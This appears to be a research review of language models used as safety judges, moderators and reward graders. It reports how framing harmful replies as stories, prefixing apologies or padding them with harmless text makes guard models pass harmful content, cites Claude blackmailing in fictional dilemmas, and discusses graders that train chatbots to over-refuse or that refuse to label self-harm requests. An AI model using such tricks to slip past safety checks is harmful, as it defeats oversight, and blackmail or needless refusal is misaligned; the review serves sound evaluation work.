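Reiss (2023), in *Testing the Reliability of ChatGPT for Text Annotation and Classification*, ran an early test of repeated labeling, in which GPT-3.5 labeled 234 texts from German-language websites as news or not news. Reiss tried ten versions of the instructions at two temperatures and repeated every combination ten times. Krippendorff's alpha between repeated runs was above 0.9 at a temperature of 0.25, but at a temperature of 1 it fell below 0.8, the usual minimum for reliable labels. Changing "classify"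 to "rate" in the instructions had a larger effect, and alpha between those two versions was at most 0.6.

*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (2023), a study from the month before Reiss's, reports that ChatGPT agreed with itself 91% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 97% at 0.2. These raw percentages sound more favorable than Reiss's results, but unlike alpha, they are not corrected for chance. Both studies found that a lower temperature made the labels more consistent.

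Newer models are more consistent on moderation itself. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Mistral Medium 3.5, on labeling 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. Each setup was run three times at a temperature of 1. Across models and setups, the median kappa between repeated runs was 0.91. The models labeled about a third of the tweets hateful on average, and at that rate a kappa of 0.91 means two runs disagree on about 4% of tweets. Llama 3.1 8B was much less consistent, with kappas from 0.19 to 0.80.

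The researchers also varied the setup while keeping the definitions the same. They asked about offensive language and hate speech together or separately, presented the tweets singly or in groups of six, and either requested a confidence score or didn't. The median kappa between two setups for the same model was 0.76, which corresponds to disagreement on about 11% of tweets at the same rate of hate speech. The median kappa with the human majority was only 0.54. Even requesting a confidence score raised the share of tweets labeled offensive by 2.3 percentage points.

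The share of tweets labeled hateful ranged from 14.5% to 53%, depending on the model and setup. Its standard deviation was about 0.4 percentage points across repeated runs of one setup and 5.7 points across different setups. A researcher who only reruns the same prompt will therefore greatly underestimate how uncertain the share is.

Waibl and colleagues also found that overall accuracy varied very little between runs. They ran most systems five times, mostly at a temperature of zero, and no system's accuracy had a standard deviation above 0.74 points. But they had left out borderline texts, on which verdicts are most likely to change. Accuracy can also stay stable while individual verdicts change.

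The same happens in other kinds of judging. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), rerunning a judge that compared two chatbots changed individual verdicts but moved the overall result by only 0.5 to 1.2 points. The paper suggests, but did not test, that contested cases may be the least stable in safety review.

Repeated judgments can also be much less stable on some questions than on others, which an average doesn't show. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models choose the better of two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the choices differed from the majority choice for that question. The median was only 4% to 6%, but eight questions per model had rates above 20%, which raised the average. Yagubyan had picked answers of similar quality and randomized their order, so some of the changes may reflect a preference for whichever answer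 came first.

### Eleven models as safety judges

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested whether language models used as safety judges repeat their verdicts, and whether irrelevant phrasing changes those verdicts. Safety specialists wrote 576 requests about child sexual abuse, other sexual content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm. Several chatbots answered them, and the researchers grouped the replies into 2,303 pairs. Eleven models, all now old, judged which reply in each pair was safer or declared a tie, with the temperature set to zero. Both researchers work at Cohere, which makes two of the models, Command R and Command R Plus.

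To test the effect of irrelevant phrasing, the researchers added an apology to the start of a reply, such as "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this," and left the rest unchanged, including any harmful content. In the tie test, the judge compared a reply with its own apologetic version, so the right answer was always a tie. The other test compared replies from two chatbots and measured how much a chatbot's win rate rose when all its replies began with an apology. The researchers presented the replies in both orders and averaged the results.

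| Judge | Votes changed on a rerun | Agreement with people | Apology, tie test | Apology, two chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 4.2% | 71% | +66 | +6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 66% | +48 | +12 |
| Command R Plus | 0.7% | 62% | −2 | +1 |
| Command R | 1.6% | 62% | −49 | −8 |
| Mistral Large | 0.5% | 68% | +39 | +1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.0% | 65% | +40 | +5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.1% | 70% | +46 | +4 |
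| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.9% | 66% | +67 | +10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.7% | 67% | +97 | +15 |
| GPT-4o | 3.1% | 68% | +83 | +13 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.6% | 69% | +76 | +12 |

On a rerun, the judges changed up to 5.7% of their votes, but no chatbot's win rate moved by more than 0.6 points, because most of the changes cancelled out. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant explain that a vote changes when the judge gives two options almost equal scores and a tiny numerical difference decides between them. If two replies really are equally safe, such a change does little harm.

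The judges' agreement with human annotators ranged from 62% to 71%, and no judge reached 60% on self-harm. The judges and annotators received different instructions, which may partly explain the low figures. The judges had to answer "tie" when two replies were equally safe, but the researchers encouraged the annotators to pick the better-written reply in such cases. Even a judge that followed its instructions perfectly would sometimes disagree with the annotators.

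The abstract says that apologies can skew a judge's preferences "by up to 98%". This refers to GPT-4 Turbo in the tie test, where the detailed results give 97. The figure is a net win rate:

net win rate = share of votes for the apologetic version − share of votes for the original

GPT-4 Turbo would score 97 if, for example, it chose the apologetic version 98% of the time and the original 1% of the time. The 98% is not the share of harmful replies that passed as safe, or the share of safety verdicts that apologies changed. It also doesn't measure how strong the preference was, because even a very slight preference can decide every vote when two texts are otherwise identical.

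The test with two chatbots is closer to real use because the replies also differ in content. In that test, an apology raised the win rate by up to 15 percentage points, which could easily reverse a ranking even though the harmful content hasn't changed. But the judges in both tests only compared replies. A moderator that labels one text at a time might be affected differently, and an apology would change its label only if the text was close to the threshold.

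Extra length mattered much less. The researchers had Command R make replies wordier without adding information. In the tie test, most of the judges that were affected preferred the shorter version, and in the test with two chatbots no win rate changed by more than 2 points. Earlier studies had found that judges prefer long answers, but the longer answers in those studies may also have contained more information.

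Larger models weren't always more consistent when rerun. Llama 3 70B changed 4.2% of its votes, compared with 0.3% for Llama 3 8B, but in the Claude and Command R families the smaller model changed more of its votes. How often a model changes its vote depends on how many pairs it scores as nearly equal and on how the server batches requests, and neither necessarily improves with model size.

In the test with two chatbots, apologies affected the larger model less in four of the five model families, but the order of the replies often affected the larger model more. Changing the order moved win rates by 18 points for Llama 3 70B and 4 points for Llama 3 8B, though Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, had the largest shift at 29 points. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest that small models may attend less to detail and so match the main points to the right reply regardless of order, but they didn't test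 this.

### Harmful replies retold as stories

Style can also affect guard models that label one reply at a time. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 chatbot replies, half of them harmful, as bulleted lists, news reports or stories. A person who hadn't seen the guard models' verdicts then labeled the new versions. The labels matched the originals for every list and story and for 99% of the news reports, so the rewriting had hardly changed how harmful the replies were.

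Stories had the largest effect. One of the four guard models was the classifier that HarmBench uses to score replies.

| Guard model | False negatives, original | False negatives, story | False positives, original | False positives, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

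The HarmBench classifier missed 18 of the 50 harmful replies instead of 6, a rise of 24 points in its false negative rate. It also flagged fewer harmless replies, as did ShieldGemma and WildGuard. The story style therefore acted partly like a higher threshold, and lowering the threshold for stories might catch some of the missed harmful replies. Llama Guard 3 moved slightly in the opposite direction, so no single correction would suit all four. The smaller changes are uncertain because there were only 50 harmful replies, and WildGuard's rise of 10 points comes from five of them.

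Eiras and colleagues also tried deliberate attacks. When they put harmless answers before and after each reply, WildGuard classified every reply as safe, including all 50 harmful ones. The HarmBench classifier handled this attack but missed 94% of the harmful replies when a long enough harmless passage followed them. Lengthening a reply with unrelated harmless text is therefore a more serious problem than lengthening it with wordier phrasing, as in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's test. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found more generally that safety judges can do little better than chance on replies produced by attacks.

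### What voting repairs

The obvious remedy for unstable verdicts is to run the moderator several times and take the majority, though this makes a consistent bias worse. Suppose each run is wrong about a text with probability p, independently of the others. A majority of five is wrong if three, four or five runs are wrong:

probability of a wrong majority = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The result depends on p and on the number of runs:

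| Chance of error in one run | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 24.7% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 98.8% |

Suppose a model moderates 1,000 harmless posts, 100 of them in a dialect it tends to misread. On each run, it has an 80% chance of wrongly flagging a post in the dialect and a 20% chance of wrongly flagging any other post. A single run wrongly flags about 260 posts, 80 of them in the dialect. A majority vote over five runs wrongly flags only about 146, but 94 of them are in the dialect. Voting therefore lowers the overall false positive rate from 26% to 15% but raises the rate for speakers of the dialect from 80% to 94%.

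If the verdict is a single "Yes" or "No" with no reasoning before it, setting the temperature to zero has nearly the same effect as a majority vote over a very large number of samples, because both give the likelier answer. It takes much less computation than the vote but entrenches bias in the same way. Waibl and colleagues report that ShieldGemma 2B caught about 25% of harmful requests in their earlier run and only 18% after they set its temperature to zero. ShieldGemma probably gave many harmful requests a probability of violation below one half. With random sampling, it would flag some of these, but at a temperature of zero it would pass them all.

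Experiments with other tasks are consistent with this arithmetic. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked models the same general-knowledge questions ten times. At a temperature of 1, the base version of Llama 3 8B was right 43% of the time on average, but its most common answer was correct on about 57% of questions. The second figure slightly overstates the accuracy of voting because it includes questions where the correct answer tied for first place. Voting did not help the larger Llama 3.3 70B, which was right about 80% of the time with or without it. On 16% of questions, it gave the wrong answer nearly every time. Operators of stronger models may therefore gain little from voting, because most of the remaining errors are consistent.

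In Reiss's experiment, majority voting made verdicts more consistent across repeated runs but not across prompt wordings. At a temperature of 1, the majorities of two sets of five runs agreed with an alpha of 0.85, above the usual minimum. But the versions that said "classify" and "rate" agreed with an alpha of at most 0.6, even with ten votes each. In Yagubyan's data, it took 11 votes on average to match the majority of 50 runs with 95% probability. Most verdicts never change, so instead of making 11 calls for every post, an operator could start with two or three and add more only if they disagree. The operator would still need another check for consistent errors, because agreement between runs is a poor guide to whether a moderator is right.

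### Juries of different models

Different models may have different biases, so a majority vote among them could correct errors that running one model repeatedly can't. The mathematical basis is the Condorcet jury theorem, by which a majority vote becomes more accurate as voters are added, provided that each voter is right more than half the time and the voters err independently.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested three juries of models. The jury of larger models agreed with people on 71% of pairs, no better than Llama 3 70B alone. The jury of smaller models reached 70%, while its members individually ranged from 62% to 69%. A platform could therefore get about the same agreement from several cheap models as from one large one, though it would have to pay for several calls.

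The third jury consisted of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. The researchers picked them partly because Claude tended to favor the second reply and Llama the first. This jury was the least sensitive to irrelevant features, but it still reacted to the order of the replies. It also reacted to apologies, because Claude and Llama, a majority of the jury, both favored them. Of the eleven models, only Command R strongly preferred replies without apologies, and it was one of the two that agreed least with people. The researchers chose the jurors using results from the same data, so the jury might do less well on new replies.

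The number of jurors can greatly overstate how much independent evidence they provide. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent votes is:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. Together, the judges provided only as much information as 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent votes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2 between judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only five independent votes. Choosing judges from different families or giving them different styles of prompt didn't remove the shared errors.

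Neither experiment involved moderation, where the correlation could be higher or lower. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that safety judges often disagree with each other, and that how much they disagree depends on the safety criterion. This shows that the judges don't all make the same errors, but the study had no reference labels to show which judges were right. An operator could measure how often jurors share errors by having people label a sample and checking how often several jurors are wrong about the same text. If most jurors wrongly flag the same dialect or miss the same kind of story, adding similar models to the jury won't correct those errors.

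## Constitutional AI: moderation prompts as training labels

A wrong moderation verdict usually affects one post, but when developers use a model's verdicts to train a chatbot, the same mistake can change how the chatbot answers everyone. A model whose verdicts serve as labels or rewards in such training is called a grader.

Human raters used to supply most of these verdicts. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, used a language model instead for the verdicts about harm. The researchers gave the model a set of written principles, called a constitution, that worked much like a moderator's policy prompt.

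### From a verdict to a reward

The process began with a chatbot trained only to be helpful. It answered prompts written to provoke harmful replies, then criticized and rewrote its own answers in the light of the principles. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers and moved on to the labeling:

1. The fine-tuned model wrote two replies to a provocative prompt.
2. The researchers drew one of 16 principles at random. One of them asks which reply is less harmful and favors what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say.
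3. A separate feedback model received the conversation, the principle, some solved examples, and the two replies as options A and B.
4. The researchers took the probabilities of the answers "A" and "B" and rescaled them to add up to 1, which gave a label such as 75% for A.
5. They trained a preference model, which gives any single reply a score, on 182,831 of these labels and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.
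6. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot wrote new replies, the preference model scored them, and training made high-scoring replies more likely.

The third and fourth steps are close to the ShieldGemma moderation call, except that the model compares two texts instead of judging one.

Crowdworkers found the resulting chatbot less harmful than an equally helpful one trained on human labels. The comparison was somewhat biased toward the new method, because these crowdworkers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, while the earlier raters who produced the human labels were asked only to choose the more harmless reply.

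### The 40–60% limit and the 16 principles

In a second version, the feedback model reasoned in writing before it chose. The reasoning usually ended by naming the better reply, so the model gave that answer a probability near 100%, even when the choice was close. Training on these labels made the chatbot's replies more extreme, so Bai and colleagues limited the probabilities. Keeping them within 20–80% helped slightly, and 40–60% helped more.

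The arithmetic of preference models suggests why. In the standard form, the difference between two replies' scores determines the probability that the first is better. If the label for A is q, training pushes the difference towards:

score of A − score of B = ln(q / (1 − q))

A label of 99% corresponds to a difference of 4.6, while a label of 60% corresponds to only 0.41. The limit therefore reduces the effect of each comparison on training without changing which reply is preferred. If the feedback model consistently prefers the wrong reply, thousands of 60% labels will still train the chatbot toward wrong replies.

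Sampling the principles was meant to make the preference model depend less on any one wording. Bai and colleagues report that the model behaved more robustly than with a single principle, but they give no measurements. Each pair of replies was labelled using only one principle, so the effects of wording were averaged across the dataset. An odd phrase in one principle could affect about one label in sixteen. But many of the principles were similar, and sampling would not remove an error they all produced.

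With too much training, the chatbot became harsh, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to provocative prompts. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage preachy or accusatory replies, which seemed to help.

### Rules and policies

"Choose the less harmful reply" leaves a great deal to the grader. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, divided the decision into small yes-or-no statements, such as whether a reply contains an apology, refuses the request or criticizes the user. A grader at OpenAI estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers added the results to an ordinary helpfulness score:

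total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Each φ is a number based on the grader's probabilities, and each w is a weight. The researchers fitted the weights on synthetic replies so that the ideal reply would score highest. They also labeled 518 replies by hand to tune the grader's prompts. They applied the rewards directly during reinforcement learning, without training a separate preference model on the grader's safety labels.

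Members of the team then judged the trained chatbots without knowing which was which:

| Training | Replies without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety labels added | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules gave the best balance, though the test had only 70 requests that called for a firm refusal. The result also depended on a strong grader. The largest grader judged about 94% of the statements correctly on average, and the smallest about 44%. Chatbots trained with smaller graders refused more harmless requests.

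In both methods, the chatbot is never given the policy and has to infer it from scores. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach a model the policy itself. A reasoning model receives the relevant policy text and writes out its reasoning and a reply. A reward model with access to the policy filters these examples. The developers then remove the policy text from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining prompts, reasoning and replies, so that it learns to recall the policy unaided. The reward model also supplies rewards during reinforcement learning, so if it consistently misinterprets the policy, the error can enter through both the filtering and the rewards.

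### Current practice

Anthropic still uses a constitution. In January 2026 it replaced the old list of principles with a document, published in full, in which it explains its reasons at length. Anthropic says Claude uses this document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses.

Model verdicts are now only part of the training process. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from doing things like blackmail in fictional dilemmas. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 transcripts that a language model judge had approved lowered the rate of such behavior only from 22% to 15%. Choosing transcripts by the preference model's score worked even worse, probably because that model was poorly calibrated for these situations. A dataset in which Claude advises users on ethical problems worked much better. Claude rewrote each reply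 in that dataset with the relevant part of the constitution in its prompt. Without this step, the rate rose from about 1% to 19%. These weren't moderation tasks, and rewriting still relies on a model's reading of the policy, so it could pass on a bias too.

OpenAI also changed its approach with GPT-5. Its safe-completion training rewards the most helpful reply the safety policy allows, instead of teaching the model to choose between answering and refusing. OpenAI reports that the newer GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones.

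### Where moderation errors enter

A classifier can introduce over-flagging before the chatbot writes anything. In the Rule Based Rewards experiment, an automatic classifier sorted requests into those the chatbot should answer and those it should refuse, and this sorting determined which rules applied. If the classifier flags a harmless question because it mentions gay people, a refusal becomes the ideal reply and an answer counts as a violation. People disagreed with the classifier on about 10% of the requests it marked for firm refusal and 15% of those it marked for an answer. Mu and colleagues warn that moving safety feedback from people to models may magnify the models' biases.

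Prompt sensitivity does more damage when every reward depends on the same wording. A developer training a chatbot like DeepSeek V3 with the strictest of Zhang's twelve safety-judge prompts would at first penalize nearly three times as many replies as with the most lenient, without having chosen a stricter policy. Randomly sampling principles would spread this risk across different wordings. Fixed yes-or-no statements reduce it by narrowing what the judge has to decide, but its answers can still depend on how each statement is worded.

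A grader that refuses to label offensive text leaves gaps in the training data. Bai and colleagues largely avoided this by using feedback models with no harmlessness training and reading the probabilities of "A" and "B", which are available even if the model's most likely response is a refusal. Mu and colleagues also used a grader trained only to be helpful, because it was more precise at labeling disallowed content. Their policy required the chatbot itself to comply with requests to classify or summarize hateful material. Training on such requests might prevent some of the refusals that make chatbots poor moderators.

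### Random flips and one-sided errors

Random errors are the easiest to tolerate. Suppose a grader should give 1 to a good reply and 0 to a bad one, but flips each verdict with probability e. The good reply earns 1 − e on average and the bad one earns e:

expected gap = (1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e

If the grader makes no errors, the gap in average reward between the good and bad replies is 1. It falls to 0.8 if the grader randomly flips 10% of its verdicts, to 0.4 at 30%, and to zero at 50%. Below 50%, the good reply still gets a higher reward on average. Because training uses many replies, random flips mostly make learning slower and less steady.

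The flip rates in the previous section were low. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its votes when Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant reran it. If each run flips independently at rate e, two runs disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). A disagreement of 5.7% then means that e is about 2.9%, and the gap is still 0.94.

Systematic errors, unlike random ones, can train a model to prefer the wrong response. For example, a hypothetical grader might pass harmless answers to requests in AAE 40% of the time and refusals of the same requests 95% of the time. The expected reward gap between answering and refusing is 0.40 − 0.95 = −0.55, so training favors refusal, and more training strengthens that preference. As with wrongful flags, a majority vote over repeated runs would make the bias worse.

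A helpfulness reward can prevent this only if it gives the answer more than 0.55 extra. If few of the requests are in AAE, the problem might not show up in the grader's overall pass rate.

Real graders also have blind spots, kinds of text they systematically misjudge. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) used the probability from Jev, a commercial safety judge, directly as a reward. In checks before training, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful replies but confidently flagged no harmless ones. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of the same 30, when about 3 would be expected if the two systems' errors were independent. Jev's errors were too lenient, the opposite of those in the invented example.

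### Reward models and African American English

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) is the closest real test of the AAE example. It tested 17 reward models, which score chatbot replies as Bai and colleagues' preference model did. These models learned from examples of preferred and rejected replies and, unlike prompted moderators, receive no written policy, so we can't infer from the results how large a prompted grader's bias would be.

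The researchers took 1,843 items from RewardBench, a standard test in which each prompt has a better and a worse reply. Software converted every text to AAE by applying ten grammar rules and then ten rules that respell words to suggest pronunciation. A reward model was correct if it scored the better reply higher.

All 17 models were less accurate on the African American English (AAE) versions of the texts than on the originals. Average accuracy fell from about 78% to 74%, and the largest drop for any model was 7 percentage points. The drop was statistically significant for 12 models. If all the errors were random flips, the expected gap would shrink from 0.56 to 0.48, which would weaken the training signal but not reverse it.

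The errors also went in both directions. For a request for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model preferred the refusal in SAE but the reply that gave the number in AAE. For a question about where to have a sick dog put down, another model preferred a sympathetic answer in SAE but a refusal in AAE. Mire and colleagues didn't report whether refusals gained overall, so their results don't show whether the invented grader is realistic.

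A second test compared the scores of the same reply in both varieties. On the converted texts, every model scored SAE higher, with Cohen's d from 0.44 to 1.03. But on 2,365 pairs written or transcribed by people, six models scored SAE significantly higher and nine scored AAE significantly higher. This seriously weakens the claim that reward models generally score AAE lower. However, the human texts were mostly social media posts with no prompt, which reward models don't usually score. For the converted texts, AAE-speaking students rated the naturalness of the respelling method at only 3 out of 5, so some of the penalty may be for odd spelling in a chatbot's reply.

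The third test supports the claim that reward models steer conversations towards mainstream English. When the prompt was in AAE, all 17 models scored replies in SAE higher, with an average d of about 0.57. The average was only slightly higher, at 0.62, when the prompt was in SAE, so the user's dialect had little effect. It is less clear whether models should favour replies in the user's dialect, since Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy than one that used SAE.

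### An audit of preference labels

A stored label usually records only which reply won. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) built labels that also record how the grader reached them. Llama 3.3 70B assigned each request a topic and answered nine yes-or-no questions about the request and the reply, such as whether the user wanted step-by-step instructions and whether the reply was a refusal. Eight fixed rules turned these answers into one of five verdicts, from "helpful compliance" down to "harmful compliance", and the reply with the better verdict won.

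Anyone with the stored answers can recompute the labels without running the model again. The researchers reproduced all 465 labels in their training set this way. They also proved that two rules with different verdicts can never apply to the same case, and found that no rule applies to 476 of the 5,120 possible combinations of answers.

None of this shows whether the model's answers were right. Lyu and Rahmani checked this by comparing its answers about 200 requests with those of six people. The model was 76% accurate on whether a request asked for step-by-step instructions, and all 43 of its errors were false alarms. On a sensitive topic, a request for instructions makes a refusal "justified" and a useful answer "harmful", so errors like these can train a chatbot to refuse even though the rules are consistent.

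The model labeled 192 of the 200 requests. The other 8 were all among the 22 that the test set marked as harmful and about self-harm, and for these the model wrote refusals or messages encouraging the person to seek help instead of labels. It labeled all 19 requests about self-harm that only seemed harmful. Its overall success rate was therefore 96%, but it failed on 36% of one of the most sensitive kinds of request. The model labeled every request in the training set, so these gaps didn't affect the chatbot the researchers trained.

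Lyu and Rahmani also changed how they produced the labels:

| Change | Labels reversed |
|---|---|
| Llama gives one overall verdict on each reply | 93 of 443 (21%) |
| Llama interprets the request again alongside each reply | 65 of 465 (14%) |
| GLM-4.5-Air interprets the request | 46 of 465 (10%) |
| Mistral Large interprets the request | 40 of 465 (9%) |

The second row shows that Llama's description of a request changed depending on which reply accompanied it in 291 of 481 pairs. The researchers solved this by having the model describe each request once and using that description for both replies, but any error in that description then affects both verdicts.

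Nobody established which version of a reversed label was correct, so a reversal isn't necessarily a mistake. The labels did affect training, and the chatbot trained on overall verdicts refused harmless requests about 5 percentage points more often. The researchers selected the pairs using their own rules, so 21% isn't a general rate of disagreement between the two methods.

### Human labels and written policies

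People usually defend model graders by pointing out that human labels are biased too. Earlier classifiers learned to flag AAE from crowdworkers' labels, and Bai and colleagues blame human raters for teaching their previous chatbot to evade difficult questions. In one of Mu and colleagues' experiments, some annotators preferred replies about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which was no help to users outside the US.

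Human-labeled data can also fail because of the examples people choose to collect. The first chatbot that Mu and colleagues trained on human safety data refused every harmless request in their test set. Only a third of the harmless requests in the data came with an example of a bad refusal, so the reward model hadn't learned to penalize refusals. The safety examples made up 1% of the reward model's training data. The researchers added bad refusals by hand and trained again, and the 84.7% in the table comes from this corrected version.

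A written policy is easier to examine and change than a set of human labels. Anyone can read a list of 16 principles, while tens of thousands of labels are, as Bai and colleagues point out, too many to read and summarize. When Mu and colleagues improved a grader's prompt, the change applied to all the data at once, whereas correcting human labels could mean collecting them again.

This argument supports writing the policy down more than it supports trusting the grader. None of the principles calls for being stricter with AAE, so reading them won't reveal that the grader is, and rerunning the grader will reproduce the bias. A developer has to look for it in the rewards, for instance by writing the same harmless request in AAE and SAE, pairing each version with an answer and a refusal, and checking whether the answer gets a higher reward than the refusal in both. Such tests cost little. When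 the company behind Jev released a new version, Lee and colleagues rescored all 4,324 of their test items for 14 cents.

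## What reinforcement learning takes from a flawed grader

If a grader wrongly rejects a few good answers during training, the trained model might avoid only those answers, or it might start refusing every request of the same kind. Wrongly accepted answers could also have either a narrow or a broad effect. Two experiments from November 2026, one with factual questions and one with harmful requests, tested how such grading errors affect the model's responses to new requests.

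### Learning when to say "I don't know"

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know", in 814 training runs. In a typical run, the model practised on 750 questions and wrote eight answers to each. Training made the answers that scored above the average of the eight more likely. Yue and Vance then tested the model on about 750 new questions.

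An answer earned 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if the grader rejected it. "I don't know" earned 0.5. If the grader accepts an answer with probability p, answering earns p on average, so it earns more than "I don't know" only when p is above 0.5.

Some runs used an answer key as the grader, and others used a small language model as a judge that estimated the probability that an answer was correct. At the usual threshold of 0.5, one judge, Qwen3.5 9B, accepted about half of Llama's wrong answers on one question set. Llama therefore learned to answer nearly everything and gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 after training with the answer key. To teach it to say "I don't know", Yue and Vance had to raise the judge's threshold. At the strictest setting, the judge accepted only about 35% of the untrained model's answers.

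A judge this strict can't avoid rejecting correct answers. If it accepts a share A of all answers and a share R of them are right, then:

share of right answers rejected ≥ 1 − A/R

Untrained Llama was right 83% of the time, and the judge accepted 37% of its answers, so the judge had to reject at least 55% of the right ones. It rejected 56%. The threshold therefore caused nearly all of these errors, but the judge's scores determined which right answers it rejected.

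### Twelve answers about former states

The Qwen judge assigned slightly lower probabilities to the capitals of countries that no longer exist. It gave "Rome" a 0.96 probability of being the capital of the Roman Republic, but the strictest threshold was above 0.98. Seventeen of the 750 practice questions were about the capitals of former countries. Llama had answered twelve of them correctly before training, and the judge rejected eleven of those answers.

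Yue and Vance then asked the trained model for the capitals of 270 other former states and 65 present-day countries. Before training, Llama had known 187 of the former capitals and all of the present-day ones. After training, it declined to answer for 98% of those 187 and 1% of the present-day ones.

Strictness alone explains part of this loss. The researchers also trained Llama with the answer key plus random rejections, and chose runs in which it said "I don't know" about as often overall. Those models declined to answer for 54% of the former capitals they had known.

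To isolate the effect of the twelve verdicts, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed list of its verdicts at a more lenient threshold, where it accepted as many answers as the answer key did. They then changed only the verdicts on the twelve correct answers. Llama declined to answer 5% of questions about unseen former capitals when the grader accepted all twelve (0% to 13% across three runs) and 90% when it rejected them all (79% to 100% across three runs). Under both graders, Llama said "I don't know" to 6% to 8% of ordinary new questions, so an operator watching that rate would not have noticed the difference.

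A stricter version, using verdicts copied from a Mistral judge, tested smaller numbers of rejections:

| Rejected answers out of twelve | Former capitals Llama declined | Former capitals Qwen declined |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

These figures are rough because each averages two runs, and Llama's 31% comes from runs of 9% and 54%. Even so, four wrong verdicts among 750 questions were enough to make Llama give up most of the category.

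The trained models also exaggerated differences in how often their judges rejected correct answers. The judge OLMo would have rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about the capitals of former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. After training with OLMo, Llama declined to answer 89% of the questions about former states' capitals but only 5% of those about present-day ones.

When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the Llama model trained with the strict Qwen judge correctly named 94% of the capitals it had declined to name. It still had most of the knowledge, and training had mostly changed whether it answered. The damage therefore looks easy to repair with further training, though Yue and Vance didn't try this.

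The effect was less reliable with live judges at the more lenient threshold. Llama declined 42% of the former capitals after training with the Qwen judge and 38% with the Mistral judge, but 3% and 7% with two others. With the Qwen judge, the rate ranged from 10% to 68% across individual runs. A developer who avoids very strict thresholds might therefore get a model that declines most of a category in one run and little of it in the next.

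Besides the problem with former states, the strict judges tended to reject correct answers to questions such as "In what country is X?" Models trained with these judges declined to answer 83% of new questions of this kind that untrained Llama had almost always answered correctly. Models trained with equally strict random rejections declined 42%, and those trained with the answer key declined 3%.

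### A jury with the same doubts

The judges shared many of their errors. When one strict judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of three other judges rejected it too in 76% to 88% of cases. A majority vote of five judges, set to accept the same 35% of answers, rejected ten or eleven of the twelve. Models trained on the majority's verdicts declined to answer for 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the former capitals they had known.

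The jury was still better than its members at separating right answers from wrong ones, so it didn't need to be so strict. At a looser setting, where it accepted about as many wrong answers as single judges did at a moderate threshold, it rejected only two of the twelve answers for Qwen and four for Llama. Yue and Vance didn't train a model with this looser jury. Four rejections had been enough to seriously damage Llama in the experiment with the Mistral verdicts, so the looser jury might not have protected the category either.

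### Errors that stay with one question

A judge's mistakes about individual answers hardly carry over to new questions. On the training questions, each judge accepted wrong answers from the model trained on its grades 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, because the model had learned which wrong answers its judge would accept. On new questions, the difference was 3 points.

Yue and Vance confirmed this with a grader whose errors had no pattern. It accepted a fixed 35% of wrong answers, chosen by a hash, which gives an arbitrary but repeatable result for each question and answer. After training, the grader accepted 83% to 85% of the model's wrong answers on practice questions but only 35% to 36% on new ones, as expected by chance. The model had memorized individual grader errors and had no way to predict which wrong answers the grader would accept on new questions.

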